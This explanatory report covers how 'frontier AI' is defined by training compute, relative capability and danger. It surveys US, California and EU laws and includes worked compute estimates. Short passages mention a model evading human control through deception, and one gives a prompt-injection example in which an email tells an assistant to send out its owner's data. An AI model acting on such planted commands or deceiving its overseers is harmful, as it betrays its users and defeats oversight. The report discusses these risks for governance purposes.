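# How "frontier" AI is defined by size, newness and capability, and which systems safety scrutiny misses as a result

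## What "frontier AI" means and why size, newness and capability were joined

Frontier AI is general-purpose AI at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Companies and governments use the term mostly to decide how much scrutiny a system gets. Frontier models get tests for dangerous abilities, a written risk assessment and sometimes outside examiners, while other models get less and often nothing. Evaluators and regulators cannot examine every AI system, because examining even one model carefully takes specialists, time and the developer's cooperation. So whoever writes the definition, whether a legislature, a regulator or the company that built the models, largely decides which systems anyone examines.

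Frontier AI has no single agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), found several in use in November 2026, based on capability relative to the best models, capability together with risk, the computing used in training, or a mixture of these. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no size threshold. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026) listed seven frontier models as of May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Much of the current wording comes from a few documents published between July 2023 and May 2024. The earliest was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a paper with 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

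### The technical vocabulary

Most frontier systems are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from text and computer code. A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input.

Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the parameters slightly. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. In one common method, which Ravindran and colleagues describe, people compare candidate answers, their choices are used to train a second model to score answers, and those scores are used to train the first model to give answers people prefer. Inference is running the finished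 model, for instance to answer a question.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications, used to train a model. Sexton likens it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone.

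A developer can keep a model's parameters, or weights, private and sell access to the model, or it can release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. This choice greatly affects safety because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

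Writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, but the distinctions are useful. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), "foundation model" stresses a model's place in the supply chain, as the base on which others build, "general-purpose AI" stresses its breadth, and "frontier AI" is relative to what other models can do. A frontier model can therefore lose that status as soon as a competitor releases something better, whereas a foundation model remains one for as long as it exists.

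### Why the largest model was usually the newest and the best

The link between size and capability rests on an empirical regularity that researchers call a scaling law. They measure a model's loss, roughly its error rate on the prediction task it trains on, and plot it against training compute. The points lie close to a smooth curve of the form

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times the compute would cut it by about 29 per cent. The returns are small for the outlay, but they are predictable, and Anderljung and colleagues observed that added compute had also reliably improved performance on many tasks beyond the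 prediction itself.

A company that wanted a better model could therefore plan one by buying more chips, gathering more data and training for longer. The leading developers did this repeatedly between about 2020 and 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind's Gopher beat it across a wide range of benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then overtook Gopher. In those years, the largest model was usually also the newest and the most capable. A single word could therefore describe all three properties, and a regulator could use whichever was easiest to observe as evidence of the others.

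This was not guaranteed to last, and the 2023 paper warned that better data and new algorithms could produce state-of-the-art performance without more compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) used pretraining compute as its example of a proxy that no longer worked.

### The 2023 definition and its three problems

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use before policymakers adopted it. *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traced it to news reports from 2018, quite a few of them Chinese. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported the science minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". At that point the phrase referred to advanced research and did not imply danger.

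Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, one with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack, and one that evades human control through deception. They chose "could" because many of the safeguards they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think any foundation model then in use had reached this level.

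The definition leaves out narrow systems, including dangerous ones. The paper cites a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it to look for them. The paper excludes such systems on the grounds that somebody who builds a narrow tool for a harmful purpose shows intent, which existing or more targeted law can address. It treats a broad model whose developer does not know what it can do as the harder case, and sets out three problems that such models pose for regulators.

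The unexpected capabilities problem arises because scaling laws predict a smooth fall in loss but not when a model will gain a particular skill. A skill can stay near zero through several increases in size and then jump, as researchers had seen with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Critics attribute the jumps to scoring, because a test that credits only exactly right answers hides steady improvement that a measure giving partial credit would show. Anderljung and colleagues answered that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would have predicted them. Skills also appear after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and access to tools or additional training on specialised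 data can add further skills.

Deployment safety is the problem of stopping people from misusing a model once they have it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways round the refusals. Attackers can also hide commands in material that the model reads, such as an ordinary-looking email containing a command for an AI assistant to send out its owner's data. Blocking a skill outright rarely solves the problem, because the same skill has good and bad uses. The ability to write persuasive copy, for example, is useful to both propagandists and company communications offices.

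The proliferation problem follows from cost. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Capabilities also spread quickly. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites. The following month a Stanford team tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation. Anderljung and colleagues found that even when a company kept its weights private, others commonly matched or improved on a new result within one to two years.

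The paper acknowledged a practical problem with using its definition to decide which models to examine. A regulator would have to judge whether a model might be dangerous before knowing whether the rules applied to it, but the examination was meant to find out whether it was dangerous. Since nobody could predict which models would be dangerous, the paper proposed that regulators presume the next models to advance the state of the art might be, which made capability a proxy for danger. A planned model's capability couldn't be measured either, so the paper suggested very large training compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, as an initial proxy for capability.

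Some of the authors preferred a definition that left out danger and covered any development aimed at novel and broad capabilities. Toby Shevlane and colleagues, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), had meanwhile given newness a separate role. They defined a frontier model as one that was close to or beyond the most capable models and also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Under this definition, a near-copy of a well-studied model would not need the full examination, however capable it was.

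### From "dangerous" to "most advanced"

On 26 July 2023, twenty days after the paper appeared, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practice. The announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models as "large-scale", able to perform a wide variety of tasks, and able to "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Size, newness and capability are all there in one sentence, and danger has gone. Read literally, the test is also one that no model can pass for long, since a model that is already out belongs to the existing models and cannot exceed itself. (The Forum later moved to a comparison with models in wide use for at least twelve months.)

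In September 2023, the British government described frontier AI both by the danger it could pose and by comparison with existing models. It explained the new name of its Frontier AI Taskforce by referring to models that could severely threaten public safety and global security, according to Making Science Public. On 26 September, it published the scope of its coming summit at Bletchley Park, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The scope, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The glossary placed frontier AI at the "cutting edge", where it offered the most opportunities as well as new risks.

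In November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed nearly the same wording in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration also covered narrow AI "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", so a narrow system could still be included because of the harm it might cause. However, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the same summit, did not cover powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

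The next definition came with voluntary obligations. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to test their frontier models for severe risks and publish safety frameworks. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models "or systems" that can do many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition no longer mentions narrow AI. It also drops the word "today's", which a reader in 2023 could have taken to fix the threshold at that year's best models. Without that word, the threshold clearly moves as models improve. Danger reappears in the obligations, which require each company to name the level of severe risk it would find intolerable. But the commitments apply only to frontier models and systems,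 so on a literal reading they don't cover a signatory's best model if it trails the leaders.

The newer Seoul definition is easier to apply, because comparing two models is simpler than deciding whether either could help to cause a catastrophe. But it is less closely tied to the reason for examining models. Under the July 2023 definition, a model left the category when people understood its risks better or society's defences improved, whereas now it leaves when other models overtake it, even though being overtaken does not make it safer.

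### Why examiners start at the top

A new dangerous ability is most likely to appear first in a model that can do more than any before it. The UK government based its summit on this reasoning. It held that a small set of harms, chiefly misuse in biological or cyber attacks and loss of human control, were most likely to arise at the frontier, where even developers sometimes could not predict what their models would do. Users, critics and attackers have at least had some time to probe older models.

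Testing the most capable models also provides information about weaker ones. Anderljung and colleagues considered a rule that if testing shows a model lacks dangerous capabilities, regulators presume the same of every model they would expect to perform worse. One expensive examination then clears many systems, which greatly reduces the work for a regulator with few staff. The presumption can be wrong, because a generally weaker model may have a better dataset or a new algorithm. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that some kinds of training data might make a system dangerous in one field even if its general scores are poor. Still, an examiner who rejected the presumption altogether would have no basis for exempting any model from testing.

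Timing is also a good reason to examine frontier models first. If others reproduce leading capabilities within a year or two, examining today's best model gives early warning of what far more people will soon have. But it is a poor reason to examine only frontier models, because by the time many people have a capability, the models that provide it may no longer count as frontier.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the law can follow frontier development without a massive increase in state capacity because so few firms do it. Only the developer can take primary responsibility for some of the work, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities. Companies that can afford the largest training runs can generally afford to comply with safety rules, and a clear exemption below that level spares universities and small firms. However,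 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that if millions of people become able to build such models, regulators might do better to concentrate on how people use them and on defences against dangerous uses.

Size, unlike capability or danger, can be known in advance. Developers plan the compute for a large training run carefully, for technical and financial reasons, but they can measure a model's abilities only as training progresses. This advantage is close to decisive for a regulator who wants safeguards in place during training. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a rule that applies only after testing comes too late to require protection against them.

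### The argument over the word

Before the summit met, Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, criticised its scope. In posts quoted on the blog Making Science Public, he complained that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda, that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The blog's own search found the phrase in 2018, which contradicts the claim that OpenAI coined it. His point about industry influence has more support. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the July 2023 paper, though in a personal capacity, according to its disclaimer. Within three weeks, those companies and Anthropic had founded the Frontier Model Forum, open only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models as the Forum defines them.

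*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) calls for rejecting the term outright. One form of the objection is that "frontier AI" is hype that directs attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes. Ravindran and colleagues list this among the term's current meanings. The word could work as marketing because "frontier" technology ordinarily means pioneering technology, so a company that announces special precautions for its frontier model is also announcing that the model is among the best in the world. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2024) object to the metaphor itself. They argue that the frontier served in American history as permission to take land and break rules, and they see the same habit in companies that train models on copyrighted work with untested legal justification. Their argument rests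 on analogy and bears more on the industry's conduct than on who should be tested. Policy documents have mostly used the label to attach duties to companies.

Sexton reports that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because those models were so effective at cyber offence and defence, which weakens the charge that the dangers are imaginary. The charge of neglect is harder to dismiss, since the British government did leave bias, misinformation and mass automation to other processes. Defenders call this a division of labour. The Center for Data Innovation argues that frontier laws should stay with exceptional risks, such as mass casualties, while other laws deal with discrimination and surveillance according to how people use a system. In reply to the charge of hype, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead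 to the effects of frontier systems, if the forecasts stay modest and close to what people already know about the technology. Sexton favours frontier rules but thinks them insufficient, because scams and deepfakes do not need a frontier model and rules for models do not cover the agent software that people build around them.

An institute that stopped using the word "frontier" would still have to choose which systems to examine, because it would have the same staff and the same long list of systems. Critics can fairly ask it to state its grounds for choosing, since "frontier" can mean the most dangerous models, the most capable, the newest or the largest, and a writer can switch between these meanings without saying so.

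## Choosing what the definition should be based on

A definition of frontier AI can be based on the computing used to train a model, how its abilities compare with those of the best models, whether it has a specific dangerous ability, who developed it, or an official's decision. Most laws combine two or more of these. These bases differ in how closely they follow the danger the law is meant to address, whether anyone can apply the test before training starts, and whether anyone outside the company can check the answer.

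### What someone has to know, and when

Developers plan **training compute** in advance, so a company can predict whether a law will apply. A regulator can also verify the figure afterwards with little room for argument, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The regulator needs the company's records to do this, because querying a finished model doesn't reveal how many operations went into training it.

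The same paper's main objection is that a definition built on two proxies, compute for capability and capability for risk, can gradually stop serving its purpose. Companies may also start to plan around the threshold, for instance by ending a training run just below it. Parameter count and training data size have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of compute, but compute tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate, so lawmakers have used the other two mainly as supplements.

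**The developer** can be identified earlier still, before it has planned any particular model. Its revenue appears in annual accounts, which auditors and tax authorities already examine. But revenue doesn't show how dangerous any one model is, because a rich company may build only harmless systems and a small one with good researchers may build a dangerous one. American laws therefore use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but not to define a frontier model.

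Measuring **capability relative to other models** requires running the same tests on the trained model and its rivals. Anyone who can use both models can repeat the comparison, so outsiders can check capability more easily than compute, unless a company keeps its model private. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a capability test stays useful when training becomes more efficient, whereas a compute threshold may not. It also warns that good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to create.

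**A specific dangerous ability** is the basis closest to the law's purpose. An examiner has to test for the ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and decide how much is too much. That takes a trained model, specialists and sometimes secret information. Few organisations apart from the developers and some government institutes can do it well. A poor score is weak evidence of safety, because the model might have scored higher with better instructions or tools. A legislature could instead define models by the risk they pose. This would let it exempt a highly capable model that is demonstrably safe, but risk is harder to measure than capability.

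Under **official discretion**, an official names the models that the rules cover, with or without published criteria, and can consider all of this evidence. Developers don't know whether their models are covered until the official decides, and outsiders can check the decision only if the official publishes reasons.

A definition based on newness would probably need discretion too. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares this approach with American chemicals law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States. Any substance missing from the list counts as new, and its maker needs permission to produce it. A similar rule for AI would release a model from the duties placed on frontier models once regulators understood it well enough. Someone would have to decide when they did, and whether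 an updated version was still the same model.

### Executive Order 14110 and the SB 1047 veto

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The main definition was based on dangerous capabilities. It covered models trained on broad data, with "at least tens of billions of parameters", that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

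A company could not easily tell from that wording whether it had to report anything. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions. Until it did, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as genes and proteins. The lower threshold covered some of the specialised models that a single compute threshold misses.

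The most capable models of the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so only a new and larger model could reach the order's threshold of 10^26. The reporting duty also extended to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model. A company can check its plans against a compute figure, but not against a list of dangerous abilities. California's legislature had already borrowed the figure when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

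The California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. Under the second criterion, the bill would still have applied to developers who learned to match the 2024 standard with a tenth of the compute.

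Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the capability test and added a cost test, so it covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At 2024 prices the cost test made no difference, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million. As prices fell, however, it would gradually have exempted even very large models. The May version would have kept covering capable models as training became cheaper and more efficient, because a model had to meet only one of the compute and capability tests. An agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

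Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He was objecting to the basis of the definition, so changing the compute threshold would not have resolved the problem. A lower threshold would have covered many harmless general-purpose models along with the dangerous specialised ones. The May version's capability test would not have helped either, because it measured general performance. To meet Newsom's objection, a law would have needed a test for particular abilities, or a separate threshold for particular kinds of training data like the one in Executive Order 14110.

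### California's second law and the laws that followed it

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same compute threshold. It became Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 laws on 29 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

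SB 53 covers only foundation models (Mayer Brown, 2025), so it still excludes the specialised models that Newsom had worried about. The duties changed much more than the definition did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt by Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, to step back from direct mandates and rely on transparency and reporting. The definition still misses the same dangerous models, but that is easier to defend when the law mostly requires disclosure.

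SB 53 applies to any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*), so a company can be covered before its model is finished. All such developers must report critical safety incidents. An analysis for the California Assembly gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

Most of the other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires it to send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from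 companies that do not comply. Before passing the bill, lawmakers narrowed it by raising the revenue threshold and removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a $100 million minimum for compute cost and also covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, as the Center for Data Innovation reports. Illinois used the same threshold in SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three state laws as enacted in October 2026 and described them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the laws share wording, companies don't have to work out several different totals, and a model below the threshold in California is also below it in New York and Illinois.

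US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the same threshold nationwide. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

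In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would cover models above 10^26 operations and let the Commerce Department change that figure by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire outside verifiers licensed by the department, which would restore at the federal level the kind of audit that California dropped.

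H.R. 9925 has made slow progress. In late August one of its supporters, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

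### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act defines its nearest equivalent to a frontier model, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", by comparison with other models. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which under Article 3(64) means abilities at least equal to those already seen in the leading general-purpose models. The developer must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

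Comparing models is difficult, so Article 51 adds a compute test. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

This arrangement puts most of the work on the developer. A model comes under the law because of its compute, which the developer knows before anyone else, and the developer must then provide evidence that the model should not be covered. The European Commission does not have to test every model above 10^25 operations to find the important ones, and a model stays covered if the developer's evidence is weak. The burden is heaviest for a company whose model is well behind the leaders, because it must either pay for evaluations to prove that the model is behind or accept duties written for more capable systems.

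The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for it to consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Europe therefore does not rely on compute alone, whereas compute was the only test for general-purpose models under the placeholder in Executive Order 14110.

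| Law or proposal | Basis | Number | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Dangerous ability, with compute as a placeholder | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Compute and training cost | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
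| AI Act (EU) | Relative capability, presumed from compute; Commission decision | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Compute, then revenue | 10^26; $500 million | All: report incidents. Large: publish a safety framework | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As California | As California | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted; amended March 2026 |
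| SB 315 (Illinois) | As California | As California | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Compute | 10^26 | Federal rules in place of state ones on model development | Discussion draft |
| H.R. 9925 (US) | Compute, then size of developer | 10^26, adjustable by rule | Safety framework, incident reports; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Introduced July 2026; not enacted |
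| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Cyber ability, at a level set by an official | Classified | Voluntary government access before release | In force; framework unpublished |

### Discretion in the federal arrangement of 2026

President Trump signed an order setting a secret threshold on 2 June 2026, while Congress was considering a public one. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order thus bases its definition on a dangerous ability. It does not mention training compute, and being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make a model covered.

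Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it can help choose. That first, limited release may come well before the public one. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

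Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different legal power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The description is partly fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to volunteer. But applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the conditions, and most developers here could not.

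The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that shortly before the deadline it was still unclear which models would count as frontier. According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* an exemption that does not appear in the order. If their report is right, the government chooses which models to examine based partly on price and openness, as well as cyber ability.

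The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November the administration declined to release key documents despite an agreement with the group, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Five months after the order, the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

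Discretion lets the NSA act faster. A model trained with modest compute but exceptionally good at hacking falls outside SB 53, and the legislature would need to pass a new law to include it. The NSA could designate it as soon as the test results came in. Even an agency with power to change a published threshold is much slower, since a new federal rule commonly takes several months to several years. Secrecy also has some value, because developers cannot train a model to score just below a level they do not know, and foreign attackers do not learn which abilities worry the agency most.

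Developers cannot plan around the federal arrangement, because a company decides how to train a model, and often promises it to customers, months before the government can test it. A company can work out at the start whether a rule of 10^26 operations covers its model, but under the federal arrangement it has to ask. Some companies are also better placed to ask than others. By September the large developers had read the framework and most open-source developers had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). When the government has not examined a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was safe, exempt or overlooked.

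Much of this loss comes from the secrecy and could be avoided. The European Commission also has discretion, but it works from published criteria. An agency could keep the test questions classified and still publish the kinds of ability it tests for, the exemptions and a list of the models it has designated. Developers would still be uncertain about a new borderline model, but they would know which kinds of ability the agency was concerned about.

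American courts limit how far Congress can rely on an agency's discretion to interpret a statute. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the legal term "small electric motor" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small, and lost because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that if Congress wants an agency to define the term, it should now authorise the agency explicitly. H.R. 9925 explicitly authorises adjustments to its thresholds. However, a power to change one number may not let an agency switch to a different measure if compute stops being useful.

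### Who must publish, report or admit testers

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $200 million trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In California, it must report critical safety incidents but does not have to publish a safety framework. A company with annual revenue of $600 million and an identical model must do both.

A much richer company might train the best model in the world with 5 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, it would have to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, and it could hardly avoid these duties by arguing that the model was less capable than the most advanced ones. California would require neither if the company had never trained a larger model.

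Executive Order 14110 would have required the developer of a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations to report to the federal government. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules don't cover such a model because they apply only to general-purpose models.

Outside testing in the United States depends more on agreements than on any of these definitions. SB 53 does not require it, H.R. 9925 has not passed, and access under the federal framework is officially voluntary. The broadest commitment so far applies to named companies and does not define models. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to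 assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the results. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

An accord of this kind avoids the difficulties of measuring models, and it covers a signatory's small models as easily as its large ones. But it is voluntary and leaves out any company that did not sign. Mistral and DeepSeek, which both appeared on Sexton's list of frontier developers in May, did not sign.

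California may soon attach much heavier duties to its definition. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, under which state-assigned evaluators would examine large frontier developers and the state's emergency services office could order a company to suspend the training, use or release of a model. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB*, saying it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's definition, the threshold of 10^26 operations, which now helps determine who files reports, would also help determine whose models the state can inspect and stop.

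## Counting training compute and what the count leaves out

A rule that covers models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations requires someone to calculate the total. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, sets out the two formulas developers usually use. One starts from the model's size and training data, and the other from the chips and the time they ran. A company that knows its own figures can check one result against the other. Outsiders usually have to guess at least one of the inputs, and a wrong guess can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

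### Counting from the model

The first formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how far each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about four more.

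The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, but in most large models it stays a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that attention takes as much compute as the rest of the work at about 50,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B, and at about 5,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which has an unusual design.

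Because the formula multiplies size by data, a smaller model can have a higher total than a larger one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B at 3.7 × 10^23 operations and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B at 1.6 × 10^23. Alibaba's model has just over half as many parameters as Meta's, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 9 trillion for Meta's.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient worked example because the company published everything the formula needs. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

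6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reports the same total. It is nearly four times the European threshold, so European law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. But it is only a little over a third of the American threshold, so California does not treat the model as a frontier model. Meta replaced the model with the Llama 4 family in April 2025.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, needs one more step because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to sub-networks called experts, and for each token the model picks 8 of 256 of them, along with one that it always uses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Only active parameters do any work, so they are the ones to count. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the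 sum is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek followed V3 with V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December, so V3 too is now a historical example.

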